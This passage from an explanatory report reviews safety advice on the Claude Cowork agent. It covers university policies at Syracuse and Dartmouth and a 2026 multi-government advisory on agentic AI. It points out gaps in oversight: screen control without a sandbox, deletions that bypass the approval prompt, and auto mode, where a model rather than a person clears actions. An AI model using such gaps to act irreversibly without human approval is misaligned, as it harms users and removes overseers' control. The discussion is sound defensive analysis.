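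This argument supports unattended work in a sandbox much better than it supports unattended screen control. Most of Cowork's intended users don't program, so by Anthropic's own reasoning they need the firmest limits. Yet screen control has no sandbox and few firm limits beyond the blocklist and the lower access levels for certain kinds of app. A person who wants to leave Claude alone would be safer giving it a task that uses only connectors and a single folder whose files could all be lost without serious harm.

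### What universities and governments advised

In February 2026, Syracuse University kept Cowork off for everyone on its Claude plan. It worried most about the lack of a central record of what Claude did. It also objected that administrators couldn't turn Cowork on for only some users, and that Claude could read or delete sensitive files in any folder a user chose.

Syracuse University changed its position on Cowork in August. According to its *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available*, students and staff can request access after watching a training video, and may let Cowork run unattended on a schedule. Glennon, in *They’re Here! Meet Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, suggests a modest first job, which is having Claude go through a busy Teams channel so that nobody has to scroll through it every Monday. A mistake there would do little harm beyond a missed post. The university's *Claude,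 for everyone at Syracuse* calls reviewing the result "the important step" and advises starting with a task where a mistake would be quick to spot.

Neither decision was about screen control, which Anthropic didn't offer on Enterprise plans like Syracuse's. But the reversal shows how quickly such judgments can go out of date. The university has dropped its February ban, so the ban is no longer a current warning.

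Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, from August, tells users to watch what Claude is doing, to manually approve actions that involve sensitive accounts or would be hard to undo, and to take extra care with scheduled tasks. This advice follows Anthropic's own safety page, in places almost point by point. Dartmouth found it worth passing on, but the guide isn't independent evidence that it works.

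Borah's guest post advises companies to keep computer use and Dispatch off until they can justify them. This advice is sometimes credited to the Cloud Security Alliance, but it isn't the Alliance's official position.

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They tell organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies say, organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether some repetitive work is necessary at all.

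The agencies wrote this guidance for governments and companies, and it doesn't mention Cowork. It is expert judgment and contains no failure rates, but parts of it apply directly to a Mac. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and they want a human to approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting important records. Cowork's deletion prompt doesn't cover deletions Claude makes by controlling the screen, so human approval isn't guaranteed for those.

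Auto mode only partly fits the guidance. The agencies recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against an organization's rules, which is close to what Anthropic's reviewer does. But they also say that people, not the AI system, should decide which actions need human approval, and that no agent should take a high-impact action without it. In auto mode, a model decides whether an action goes ahead, and if it wrongly allows one, no person is asked to approve it.
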